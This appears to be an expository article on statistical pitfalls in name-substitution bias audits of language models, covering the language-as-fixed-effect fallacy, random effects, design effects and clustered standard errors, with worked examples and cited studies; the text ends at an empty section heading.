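# Names as random effects and the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in bias audits

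## Name-substitution audits and the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

A name-substitution audit tests a language model for bias by submitting prompts that are identical except for a personal name and comparing the outputs. If a résumé scores higher under names common among White Americans than under names common among Black Americans, the auditor attributes the gap to race, because only the name changed. But each name also has its own associations with age, social class and particular famous people, and audits often use only a handful of names to represent a whole group.

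Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with words decades before anyone audited a language model. An experimenter who compares people's reactions to twenty nouns and twenty verbs wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but a test that accounts only for differences between people supports a conclusion about just those forty words. The *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* is generalising to a population of words from a test that treated the sampled words as the whole population.

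### The parts of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model rates job applicants differently by race. She writes an accountant's résumé to serve as the *profile*, the résumé, loan file or case description to which a name is attached. She also writes a *template*, the fixed instruction that asks for a score from 0 to 100 and leaves a gap for the name. She picks five women's names common among White Americans and five common among Black Americans, and submits the résumé 100 times under each name. A request and its answer together are one *call*, so she makes 1,000 calls. She repeats the requests because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt may get a 74 and then a 68.

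Here are some invented results, each the mean of 100 calls:

| Names common among White women | Mean score | Names common among Black women | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 77 | Keisha | 68 |
| Anne | 69 | Ebony | 73 |
| Jill | 74 | Latoya | 65 |
| Laurie | 71 | Tamika | 71 |
| Allison | 69 | Aisha | 68 |
| **Average** | **72** | **Average** | **69** |

The auditor wants to estimate the *group effect*, the average difference in output between the two groups' names, across the whole population of names she wants to draw conclusions about. Her estimate is three points. Names also differ within each group. Emily does eight points better than Anne, and Ebony eight points better than Latoya. A *name effect* is the difference between one name's average output and its group's average, and the *name variance* is the variance of these effects within a group. The profile and template could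 also vary, but this auditor used only one of each. Output also varies between calls with the same prompt.

Names and templates enter the design differently. Names are *nested* in groups, since each name belongs to one group only: there is no Black-group Emily to compare with the White-group Emily. Names and templates are *crossed* when every name appears in every template. Because the same résumé appeared under all ten names, anything it adds to every score drops out when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. (A different résumé might still change the gap itself.) The quirks of individual names do not drop out, because the two groups have no names in common. What she observes is therefore a sum:

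observed gap = group effect + difference in average name effects + difference in average call noise

Name effects average zero over the whole population of names in a group by definition, but usually not over a sample of five. If the five White-group names happened to lie two points above the average for all such names, and the five Black-group names one point below theirs, the three-point gap would appear even with no group effect. Running 10,000 calls per name instead of 100 would nearly eliminate the call noise but would not change the name term, because the ten names would be the same.

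### Fixed and random effects

Researchers can treat a factor such as names as a *fixed effect*, where the conclusion covers only the levels in the study, or as a *random effect*, where those levels are a sample from a larger population to which the conclusion should extend. The same ten names can be either, depending on the claim. An auditor who reports that the model scored five of the names three points above the other five is treating names as fixed. The claim that the model favours White applicants treats them as random, because it also covers similar names, most of which the auditor never tried.

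Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, apply this rule to their own field. A researcher who compares certain dialects because they interest her can treat dialect as fixed, but one who wants to generalise across dialects should treat it as random. Similarly, a study of Chinese and Korean learners of English may treat language as a fixed effect, but its conclusions then apply only to Chinese and Korean.

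The sample size also depends on the claim. In an example from Winter and Grice, 28 data points come from four people, so N is 4 for a claim about people in general. Likewise, the auditor with 1,000 calls has a sample of ten names for a claim about names in general. A *call-level analysis* treats each of the 1,000 calls as an independent observation. A *by-name analysis* averages the calls for each name and treats the ten averages as the observations, five in each group.

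An auditor usually cannot avoid the problem by testing every name. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that there are so many possible words and sentences that the materials of most studies have to be a sample. There are fewer first names than sentences, but parents keep inventing and respelling them, and adding surnames soon produces more combinations than an auditor could test. If a claim concerns only a closed list of names, however, the auditor can legitimately treat names as a fixed effect.

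### Two experimenters, both significant, both wrong

The psychologist Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert H. Clark named it in his 1973 critique of language statistics in psychological research, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Clark illustrated it with a thought experiment of Coleman's, which Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell as follows.

Two hypothetical experimenters study how well people perform a task on words, such as spelling or typing. T measures performance, N is the set of all English nouns, and V is the set of all English verbs. Experimenter A believes that people do better on nouns, T(N) > T(V), and Experimenter B believes the opposite, T(N) < T(V). Both are wrong, because T(N) = T(V). Experimenter A draws some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds that they do significantly better on her nouns. Experimenter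 B draws different words, also at random, and his participants do significantly better on his verbs. Each rejects the hypothesis of no difference and claims firm evidence for a false theory.

A's nouns happened to be a little easier than her verbs, and B's nouns a little harder than his verbs, though neither experimenter cheated or miscalculated. Because each experimenter gave every participant the same words, testing more participants kept reproducing the chance difference between those words. Ball and colleagues think it credible that any new group of participants would replicate each result if given that experimenter's words. The error is inferring "nouns beat verbs" from "these nouns beat these verbs", which assumes that any other draw of words would have given the same result.

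In a name-substitution audit, names take the place of words and model calls take the place of participants. Auditor A has the table above. Auditor B draws ten other names from the same two populations and gets the reverse, 69 for the White group and 72 for the Black group. Suppose the model's average scores are equal over all the names in the two populations. If single answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, chance variation across 500 calls per group produces a gap of more than about 1.2 points in only one audit out of twenty. Both three-point gaps are therefore significant at the 5% level in the ordinary test. Auditor A reports that the model disfavours Black applicants, and Auditor B reports that it disfavours White applicants. Either auditor can rerun her audit with the same names and get the same answer, which a reader may well mistake for a successful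 replication.

The analogy with the psychologist's experiment is imperfect, and the difference leaves the auditor worse off. A thousand participants are a sample of people, so the psychologist has generalised properly over one of her two populations. A thousand calls to one model sample only that model's randomness. Calls are also easy to add, so an auditor can reach a very small p-value with very few names.

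Clark's own remedy was a test statistic, min F′, that treats participants and words alike as samples.

### From words to people

The argument also applies to stimuli other than words. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, applied it to social psychology, where the stimuli are often people. They think researchers need *stimulus sampling*, the use of several instances of a category, whenever the instances might differ in ways that affect the outcome. In one of their examples, White participants watch a staged robbery by either a Black or a White actor. They misidentify the Black actor more often, and the researchers conclude that White eyewitnesses have more difficulty identifying Black people. Because only one actor represents each race, Wells and Windschitl put the experiment's functional sample size at one, however many witnesses take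 part.

They also think that asking whether the result generalises understates the problem. With one instance per category, anything peculiar to that instance is confounded with the category, so the researcher can't say what caused the difference even in her own data. In their clearest example, a researcher who believes that people with polysyllabic names seem more intelligent has participants judge an essay by "Fred" or by "Mirajoul". Nobody would accept the result as a finding about syllables, because Mirajoul differs from Fred in apparent ethnicity and much else. Yet readers accept one man and one woman as a test of gender. Their suspected explanation is that readers overlook the variety within familiar social categories but notice it within an unfamiliar one such as "polysyllabic names".

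They exempt designs in which the experimenter manipulates something other than the single stimulus. If all participants see the same face under different instructions, the face cannot explain a difference between instructions, though the result might not hold for other faces. The same is true of the single résumé in the audit above, but not of the names, which differ between conditions.

Research on child witnesses shows how studies can reach conflicting results when they ignore variation between stimuli. Some studies found that mock jurors believed young children less than adults, others found no difference, and others found that jurors believed six- to eight-year-olds more. All the witnesses in a study gave the same scripted testimony, but most studies used one child and one adult. Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven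 mock jurors rate each witness. Credibility varied far more between witnesses of the same age than between ages, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Most of the earlier studies had in effect compared two individuals rather than two age groups, and the published results went in both directions, as in Coleman's thought experiment.

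Even when the groups really differ, a researcher may draw a high instance from the lower group and a low one from the higher group, and get a significant result in the wrong direction. Wells and Windschitl call this *diametrical error*. They imagine 14 children and 14 adults spread evenly along the credibility scale, with the adults higher but half of each group overlapping the other. The child is ahead in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, so a study that picks one of each at random gets the direction wrong 10.7% of the time. Adding participants makes the wrong result more likely to be significant.

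In the same article, Wells and Windschitl reject two defences of small stimulus sets that would tempt an auditor. The first is that an interaction rules out a peculiarity of the name. They see no reason why such a peculiarity should show up for every type of job, since a particular name can interact with the type of job just as a group can. If the model scores Keisha below Emily for managerial jobs but not for clerical ones, the difference could still come from the particular names. The second defence is that the effect is too large to come from a quirk, but comparing the most credible eight-year-old with the least credible adult would also give a very large effect, even if the two age groups were equally credible on average.

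Choosing "typical" instances is less safe than it seems, because instances that seem typical may be closer to a category's ideal than to its middle. This may be true of the Rolling Stones for rock and Beethoven for classical music. An auditor who picks the names that most strongly signal a group could likewise be picking ideal examples rather than ones near the middle.

Trained researchers can easily miss the flaw in generalizing from one or a few people to a whole group. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and students a description of a fictional study in which a man and a woman asked passers-by for directions. The man got help 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the fictional researcher concluded that the asker's gender mattered. The email asked recipients to list the study's flaws. When the description said only "male accomplice" and "female accomplice", 8% of the faculty who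 replied objected that the study had used only one man and one woman. When it called the pair Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Only 48 faculty members replied, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. An audit report that refers to "Black applicants" instead of "Keisha, Ebony, Latoya, Tamika and Aisha" makes the flaw hard to see in the same way.

The warnings had little effect on practice. Thirteen years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, still described stimulus variation as a "largely ignored problem". One of their examples is close to a name audit. In studies of implicit attitudes, experimenters show participants pictures of specific African American and White people, sampled in some way from the many they might have used, but seldom account for that sampling in the analysis. Judd and his colleagues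 attributed this partly to older statistical procedures, which were hard to apply when both participants and stimuli were random. They proposed mixed models as a more workable alternative and tried them on three well-known published data sets.

By 2024 researchers had applied the argument to language models, though to criticize claims about capability. Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, simple tasks with one correct answer and collected about 37,000 responses, normally 500 per condition. In one task the model had to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. With 15 items, it was right 61.2% of the time under one wording of the question and 88.6% under another with the same meaning. With 20 items, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. The usual margin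 of error for 500 trials is at most about 4.5 percentage points, but it accounts only for random variation in the lists, so the 48.2% result supports a claim about counting those two fruits under one wording of the question, not about counting 20 items in general.

The percentages come from an old model, and two wordings are too few to show how much accuracy varies across all possible wordings. But they are enough to show that a change that looks irrelevant to a person can affect a model. This applies to an audit's template as well as its names, so an auditor who uses only one template is drawing a conclusion from a sample of one wording.

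## How ignoring differences between names inflates significance

Auditors A and B each got a significant result from a model that scored the two populations of names equally. The chance of such a result depends on how much names differ within a group, how much answers vary from call to call, and how many names and calls the auditor uses. The auditor can calculate that chance before making any calls by guessing the size of the two kinds of variation.

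### The variance of the gap

Each score is a sum of four parts:

score = mean + group effect + name effect + call noise

The group effect applies to only one group's scores. We assume that in both groups the name effects have variance σ²_name and the call noise has variance σ²_call. The auditor independently draws N names per group and makes m calls with each name.

The average of the m calls under one name contains the whole of that name's effect, because every call used the same name, plus the average of m separate draws of call noise. Its variance is therefore σ²_name + σ²_call/m. Averaging over N names divides this by N. The auditor then subtracts one group's average from the other's, and since the variances of two independent averages add up, the result doubles:

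variance of the gap = 2(σ²_name/N + σ²_call/(N·m))

The number of calls appears only in the second term. With unlimited calls that term vanishes and the variance settles at 2σ²_name/N, which only more names can reduce. (The same floor limits an audit's power to detect a real group effect.)

In the invented accountant audit, the five name averages within each group have a variance of about 10.75. With a call noise of 10 points and 100 calls per name, about 1 of that comes from noise and about 9.75 from the names themselves. The formula then gives the gap a variance of 4.3 and a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the three-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Counting only call noise gave a standard error of 0.63, which made the same gap look almost five standard errors wide.

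A call-level analysis divides the name variance by N·m, the number of calls in a group, instead of by N, and arrives at 2(σ²_name + σ²_call)/(N·m). That would be right if the auditor had drawn a new name for every call. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering raises the variance of an estimate above its value for independent observations:

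design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, σ²_name/(σ²_name + σ²_call), is the share of total variance that comes from differences between names. The design effect is 1, and the call-level analysis is correct, if names do not differ or if the auditor uses each name only once.

### A false positive every other time

Suppose an auditor uses 5 names per group and 200 calls per name. Name effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, call noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and there is no group effect. Names would look unimportant in these data because they account for less than 4% of the variance (1/26), and two answers to the same prompt usually differ by far more than the average scores of two names do.

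The correct variance of the gap is 2(1/5 + 25/1,000) = 0.45, which gives a standard error of 0.67. The call-level analysis gives a variance of 2 × 26/1,000 = 0.052 and a standard error of 0.23. The correct variance is 8.7 times as large, which matches the design effect formula, 1 + 199/26.

The call-level test declares a gap significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.23, or about 0.45 points. But when the true standard error is 0.67, 0.45 points is only two-thirds of a standard error. If there is no real gap, a normally distributed estimate will fall further than that from zero about half the time, so the risk of a false alarm is about 50%, not the 5% the auditor expects.

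Here is the same audit with different numbers of calls:

| Calls per name | Correct standard error | Call-level standard error | Design effect | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 8.7 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 78 | 82% |
| 20,000 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 770 | 94% |

Going from 200 to 20,000 calls per name barely reduces the correct standard error, while the call-level standard error falls by a factor of ten. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the number of independent calls that would be equally informative. At 200 calls per name, the 1,000 calls in each group are as informative as about 116 independent ones. At 20,000 calls per name, the 100,000 calls in each group are as informative as about 130, and more calls per name would not raise that number further.

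False positives remain common even when names differ less. If the standard deviation between names were half a point instead of one, names would account for about 1% of the variance, but an audit with 2,000 calls per name would still produce false positives 67% of the time.

The call-level analysis overstates the precision of the estimated gap but does not bias it. When there is no true gap, the estimate averages zero over many draws of names, and false positives favour each group equally often.

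### Why cheap calls make matters worse

The formula also applies to studies of people, but there the drawbacks of collecting more observations limit m. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, explain that an employer who receives several may compare the applicants more directly than usual, which can reduce the discrimination the study detects. Seeing more applicants may also change the employer's idea of the applicant pool. Sending four résumés of varying quality probably does no harm when a low-level opening attracts hundreds of applications, but sending four strong ones for a job with perhaps twenty qualified applicants can bias the results and hurt the company.

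An auditor of a language model faces none of these obstacles. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a peer reviewer, submitted the same manuscript repeatedly, relying on the model's lack of memory between sessions. It used 40 synthetic author names and repeated each combination of author, institution and field 50 times per prompt, for a total of 402,500 responses. Repetition is useful because it holds the quality of the paper fixed, but it also produces roughly 10,000 responses per name. If names accounted for 1% of the variance, a call-level comparison of two groups of names at that scale would have a design effect of about 100.

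The second reason has to do with people themselves. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, give an approximate formula for simple experiments in which n participants respond to k stimuli. The inflation depends on the ratio

(E + kP + nS) / (E + kP + S)

where E is the error variance, P the variance between participants and S the variance between stimuli. Participant variance, which the usual analysis of a psychology experiment already allows for, sits in both halves of the fraction and pulls the ratio towards 1.

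In an audit of a single model, the participant variance P is zero. With calls in place of participants, the ratio equals the design effect derived above, which is 8.7 in the worked example. If 200 people had rated the ten names instead, with the same name variance and noise but a participant variance of 5, the ratio would be 3.6. The standard error in that study would still be too small, but by much less than in the audit.

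Reducing the model's randomness does not help either. If every call under a name returned the same score, the intraclass correlation would be 1 and the design effect would equal m, the number of calls per name. Two hundred calls under one name would then provide no more information than one call.

### Names as the unit of assignment

The argument so far assumes that each name adds its own component to the scores. Economists have a separate argument that does not depend on this assumption. It is relevant to an auditor who might reject the model or consider the correlation in her data too small to matter.

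Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, examine when a researcher should use *clustered standard errors*, which allow observations in the same cluster, such as residents of the same state, to be related. In their framework, the uncertainty in an estimate comes from which units were sampled and which of them received the treatment. They think the usual reason for clustering, that observations in a cluster resemble each other, is the wrong criterion. If treatment is assigned to whole clusters, so that all members of a cluster have the same value, the researcher must cluster even if she sampled the individual members at random.

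In a name-substitution audit, the treatment is the group signal. Each name belongs to one group, so every call under that name carries the same signal, which makes names the clusters. Randomising the order of the calls, or which résumé goes with which name, doesn't change this. The parallel with a cluster-randomised trial is imperfect because nobody randomly assigns Emily to a group, as an experimenter might assign villages to a vaccine, but in both designs the treatment never varies within a cluster.

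Abadie and colleagues show how much this can matter with 2,632,838 people from the 2000 US Census, divided into 52 clusters (the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia). They regress the logarithm of earnings on whether at least 55% of the residents of a person's state had some college education. Everyone in a state has the same value, just as every call under a name has the same group, so the sample in effect has 52 clusters rather than 2.6 million people. The coefficient is 0.1022. Its ordinary standard error, which allows for unequal variances but not for clustering, is 0.0012, and its clustered standard error is 0.0312, about 26 times larger. Accounting for clustering moves the estimate from 85 standard errors above zero to a little over three.

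The argument also explains why a résumé shared by all the names does not cause the same trouble. Abadie and colleagues (2017), in an earlier draft of the paper, discuss a textbook formula that multiplies the ordinary variance by

1 + (correlation of errors within clusters) × (correlation of treatment within clusters) × (cluster size)

The second correlation is 1 for names, because all calls under a name share a group, and the worked example again comes to about 8.7. It is close to zero for résumés that appear equally often under every name, so the formula predicts no inflation no matter how strongly scores depend on the résumé.

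The formula can mislead, though. Abadie and colleagues simulated about 100,000 units in 100 clusters, setting the treatment effect to +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half. Both correlations were 0.001, yet the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one 0.004. An audit would have the same structure if the gap favoured one group on some résumés and the other on the rest.

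The ordinary standard error was correct in that simulation because the sample included all 100 clusters in the population. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time, while the clustered intervals were far too wide and contained it every time. If the 100 clusters had been drawn from a population of 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. The auditor cannot tell from the data which case applies, so she has to choose the standard error based on her claim, just as she does when choosing between fixed and random effects.

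Abadie and colleagues offer a less pessimistic alternative to clustered standard errors, but it doesn't suit name audits. When they used each person's own college attendance as the treatment, their formula gave a standard error of 0.0035, compared with 0.0012 for the ordinary method and 0.0269 for the clustered one. The formula estimates the treatment effect inside each cluster, so it needs treated and untreated units in the same cluster, and no name has both. For treatments that are constant within clusters, they know of no general improvement on the clustered standard error.

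Some studies of language models already cluster their standard errors. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares the biases of people and models in their ratings of *vignettes*, short descriptions whose attributes the researchers vary. It draws 200 responses per vignette from each model and clusters the standard errors by vignette, because all 200 come from the same output distribution. For the human ratings, it clusters by respondent. Clustering by vignette is a sound correction for repeated draws, but in a name audit it would not account for names that recur across vignettes. If the same name occurs in twenty vignettes, the responses to it fall into twenty separate clusters, which the analysis treats as independent.

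### How large the inflation is in real data

The worked example uses invented variances, but researchers in two fields have measured the inflation by analysing the same data with and without allowing for differences between stimuli.

Westfall and colleagues measured this inflation in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They compared the standard analysis, which treats participants as a sample but stimuli as fixed, with a model that also includes a random effect for each stimulus. In most of their data sets, the standard test statistics were 50 to 200% too large. The worked example is near the top of that range. Its design effect of 8.7 multiplies the test statistic by the square root of 8.7, or about 2.9, which makes it about 190% too large.

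One example comes from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. In the data analyzed, 111 participants looked at 20 faces, half angry and half fearful, and at three geometric shapes. The amygdala, a region that many studies link to emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes, with a z statistic of 26 in the standard analysis. When the model allowed for differences between stimuli, z fell to 2.8. For angry against fearful faces, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which leaves no evidence of a difference. The same comparison was repeated in 100 regions across the brain, with a threshold of z = 3. Responses to faces and shapes differed in 59 regions in the standard analysis and in 2 in the new one. For angry against fearful faces, the number of regions fell from 27 to none.

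Some of this drop may not come from real differences between faces. In simulations with no stimulus variance, the new model still lowered the standardized effect by about 18% with 16 stimuli, though not with 32. Participants also saw the stimuli in the same order, so the model's estimate of stimulus variance may include order effects. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from 26 to 2.8.

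The pattern across data sets also fits the theory. In one task, the mental arithmetic problems came from a pool of more than 7,000, and the average z fell by only 4%. In the language condition of the same task, nearly all participants heard the same six stories, and the average z fell by 45%. In another data set, each participant saw 60 of 120 pictures, and the standard statistics were typically about 18% too large. This is somewhat reassuring for auditors, because the error becomes small when a study has many different stimuli.

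The fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces, had the strongest face effect in the standard analysis, at z = 31. In the corrected analysis, it showed no significant difference between faces and shapes, because its response varied so much from face to face. Similarly, in a bias audit, a language model that reacts strongly to individual names could produce very large test statistics in a call-level analysis while providing only weak evidence about groups.

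To see how many studies were vulnerable to this problem, Westfall and colleagues randomly sampled 100 fMRI experiments from 94 papers. In 63 of them, the researchers used several stimuli per category and evidently meant to generalise beyond them. Some of the other 37 were also vulnerable because they used a single stimulus per condition, which made it impossible to estimate how much stimuli vary. The 63 findings were not necessarily false, but in simulations with no true effect, the standard analysis gave false positives up to 65% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%.

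In *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016) reanalysed data closer to a name audit. The data came from three implicit attitude tasks, each applied to race, politics and self-esteem, with an average of 3,206 participants. Such tasks try to measure attitudes indirectly, for example from how quickly people sort Black and White faces when each group shares a response key with good or bad words. The traditional test statistic was too large in all nine comparisons, by about 60% on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 109%).

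The stimuli in these tasks seemed to vary very little. In the race version of the sorting task, differences between stimuli in the effect under test made up about 0.01% of the random variance. Significance was still inflated because most of the tasks used only 10 to 28 stimuli and thousands of people responded to them. The worked example showed the same pattern, with names explaining less than 4% of the variance. An auditor therefore can't dismiss name effects because they are small next to the call noise.

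Inflated statistics do not always lead to wrong conclusions. Eight of the nine effects remained significant in the corrected analysis, and the sorting task's effects were still more than 20 standard errors from zero. A 60% inflation matters a great deal when a result is two or three standard errors from zero in the ordinary analysis, but very little when it is fifty standard errors from zero.

Keough (2026) gives a recent figure for language models in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, a preprint about simulated psychiatric patients. He asked four models to fill in mental-health questionnaires as members of 120 demographic cohorts, defined by race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times for each cohort under each of two framings, a clinician's intake record and a first-person description, for a total of 28,800 responses. Keough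 analysed the averages of the *design cells*, each a combination of one model and one cohort, because the 30 answers in a cell are repeated draws from one distribution. He reports that treating all 28,800 responses as exchangeable would have understated the standard errors by a factor of four to seven.

The clusters here are design cells, not names, so the figure does not measure name variance. It is also probably larger than names would produce. With 30 draws per cell, a fourfold understatement implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. That is plausible for cells that differ openly in income, race and gender identity, but it would be very high for names within one group. The upper end of the range can't come from the 30 draws alone, because even identical answers within each cell would give a factor of only √30, or about 5.5. Combining the two framings may explain it, since that would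 give 60 draws per model and cohort and raise the maximum factor to 7.7.

Keough also found that cells sharing a model or a cohort were not independent. Allowing for this made the standard errors another 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those based on cell averages, though it did not change the sign or significance of any result in his comparisons with real population data. Name audits can have the same layered structure when several models receive the same names. A name that scores low in one model may also score low in the others, in which case adding models increases the number of calls but not the number of names.

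## How a few names can decide a group result

Language models learn about names from much the same text, but what they learn differs from name to name, even when two names signal the same race and gender. Part of this difference arises before the model does any computation.

### Why names in one group get different answers

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which can be one token, and Emilee, which can become "Emi" and "lee". The model can therefore get different kinds of input from two names that look almost the same to a person.

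Nayeem and Rafiei looked up nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register in 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were in all 12. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with White voters were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black voters. The figure was 64.8% for White men's names and 12.1% for Black women's. Short and frequent names are more likely to be a single token, but a gap between the groups remained after Nayeem and Rafiei allowed for length and frequency.

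To test whether the number of tokens in a name matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair belonged to the same race and gender group and were similar in length, frequency and how strongly they signalled the group, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. The prompts concerned fellowships, hiring, clinical assessments and loans. At intermediate layers of the model, they read off the probabilities of a list of adjectives and weighted each adjective by how well it suited the task. For a fellowship, "excellent" counted +5, "promising" +0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half to measure the difference between single-token and multi-token names.

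On average across three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), the single-token names scored higher in all four settings, by 0.131 for fellowships and 0.072 for hiring. Without the weights, the difference is 2 or 3 percentage points more probability on the adjectives that suit the task. In a clinical assessment, those are words like "worried" and "ill", so a higher score means more concern about the patient. Most of the effect came from one model, Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B the differences were at most 0.026, and in Ministral-3-3B the single-token names scored lower on loans.

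In the models' answers, however, the fellowship gap shrank, and the gaps for hiring and clinical assessment changed sign. An auditor therefore can't use the number of tokens in each name to predict which names will score higher or to correct for the effect. Nayeem and Rafiei also could not observe how often each name occurred in the training text. That frequency may affect both whether a name gets its own token and what the model learns about it.

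Earlier researchers had suspected that a name's frequency affects how models treat it. Nayeem and Rafiei cite Shwartz and colleagues (2020) and Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) for finding that names leave distinctive traces in a model's internal representations and that models represent rarer names less reliably. An and Rudinger (2023) then showed that a first name's demographic associations, frequency and number of tokens can each contribute to a model's bias about it.

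Famous people are another plausible cause. If most of what a model has learned about a rare name comes from articles about one politician or athlete, some of that person's reputation may end up attached to an accountant's résumé. Names also suggest an age, because they go in and out of fashion, and a social class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found a clean example in New York birth records. About 92% of the boys named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. A model that has picked up this difference could score the two names differently even though they signal race equally well in the birth records. Within a group, such differences add to the name variance. (If one group's names suggest a lower class across the board, the result is a systematic confound,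 which more names will not remove.)

### One name out of ten

Suppose an auditor tests five names per group and makes 200 calls with each. In the comparison group, all five names have an average score of 70. In the other group, four names average 70 and the fifth averages 60, perhaps because a notorious criminal has the same name. That group's average is (4 × 70 + 60)/5 = 68, so the auditor finds a 2-point gap that comes entirely from one name.

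If the scores under each name have a standard deviation of 5, their variance is 25. In the group with the odd name, the spread between names adds another 16, for a total of 41. With 1,000 calls per group, the call-level analysis gives

standard error = √(41/1,000 + 25/1,000) ≈ 0.26, so z = 2/0.257 ≈ 7.8

A z of 7.8 would normally settle the matter. But the by-name analysis sees only ten numbers. The averages 70, 70, 70, 70 and 60 have a sample variance of 20, and the comparison group's averages have a variance of zero, so

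standard error = √(20/5 + 0/5) = 2, so t = 2/2 = 1.0

A t of this size is unremarkable, because about a third of ten-name audits with no group effect would produce a t at least this far from zero by chance.

Making the odd name more extreme does not change this. If it averaged 20 instead of 60, the gap would grow to 10 points and the call-level z to about 15, but t would still be 1. When one name out of N lies d points from the rest and nothing else varies, the gap and its standard error both equal d/N, so t is always 1. One name alone therefore can't produce a significant by-name result, however badly the model treats it.

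The low score for the one name is still real. An average of 200 calls has a standard error of only about 0.35 points, so a 10-point difference is too large to be due to chance, and people with that name have reason to object. But one name's score gives the auditor almost no evidence about the group.

### Plots, leave-one-name-out estimates and shrinkage

The simplest way to catch this is to plot each name's average as a dot, with one column per group and a bar on each dot showing the noise across its calls. In the example, nine dots sit at 70 and one at 60, which looks like one unusual name rather than a difference between groups. The bars are needed because, with few calls per name, the dots will scatter widely even if the model treats all the names alike. The plot doesn't show how much each name contributes to the gap, and this is hard to judge by eye when there are dozens of names.

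*Leave-one-name-out estimates* measure each name's contribution to the gap. The auditor recalculates the gap once for each name, leaving that name out. The gap is 0 without the odd name, 2.5 without any one of the other four names in its group, and still 2 without any one of the comparison names. Leaving out a name shifts its group's average by the name's distance from that average, divided by N − 1, where N is the number of names in the group. The odd name is 8 points below its group's average of 68, so leaving it out raises the average by 8/4 = 2 points, which is the whole gap. In a group of 50 names, leaving out a name 8 points from the average would shift the average by only 0.16 points.

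Leaving out one name at a time can fail when two names are unusual. Suppose two of the five names average 60 and the other three 70. The gap is now 4 points. Leaving out one of the low names reduces it to 2.5, and leaving out one of the others raises it to 5, so a gap remains whichever name is left out. Leaving out both low names would reduce it to zero. The auditor could leave out names two at a time, which takes 45 calculations for ten names, but the plot shows both low dots at once.

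Unusual names can also cancel out. If one of a group's five names averages 60, another 80, and the other three 70, the group average is 70. When the comparison group also averages 70, the audit finds no gap, even though the model treats two of the five names very differently from the rest. Leave-one-name-out estimates do help here, because dropping the low name moves the gap 2.5 points in one direction and dropping the high name moves it 2.5 points in the other.

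A gap can keep its sign in every leave-one-name-out estimate and still not be significant. In the invented accountant audit, the three-point gap falls to 1.75 without Emily and rises to 4 without Ebony, so it favours the White names whichever name the auditor drops. But in the by-name analysis it is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. These estimates also don't justify deleting an inconvenient name. If the auditor drew it from the population she wants to describe, that population probably contains similar names that she did not draw.

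The third diagnostic, *shrinkage*, deals with noisy averages by pulling each name towards its group:

shrunken estimate = group average + w × (name average − group average)

w = σ²_name / (σ²_name + σ²_call/m)

The weight w is the share of the variance in the name averages that comes from the names themselves. If the standard deviation is 1 point between names and 5 points between calls for the same name, then 20 calls per name give a weight of 0.44, and a name whose average is 4 points below its group's is estimated to be 1.8 points below. With 200 calls per name, the weight is 0.89 and the estimate is 3.6 points below. This weighting keeps an auditor from making too much of a name that happened to get a few bad answers.

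Shrinkage usually assumes that name effects follow a bell curve, so it can pull a truly exceptional name too far towards the others when there are few calls. The auditor also has to estimate the name variance from the same data, and five names per group are too few to estimate it well. If every name has the same number of calls, shrinkage doesn't change a group's average. The gap in the example therefore stays at exactly 2 points, and readers of a table of shrunken estimates have to look at the individual rows to see that the gap depends on one name.

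### A hiring experiment, name by name

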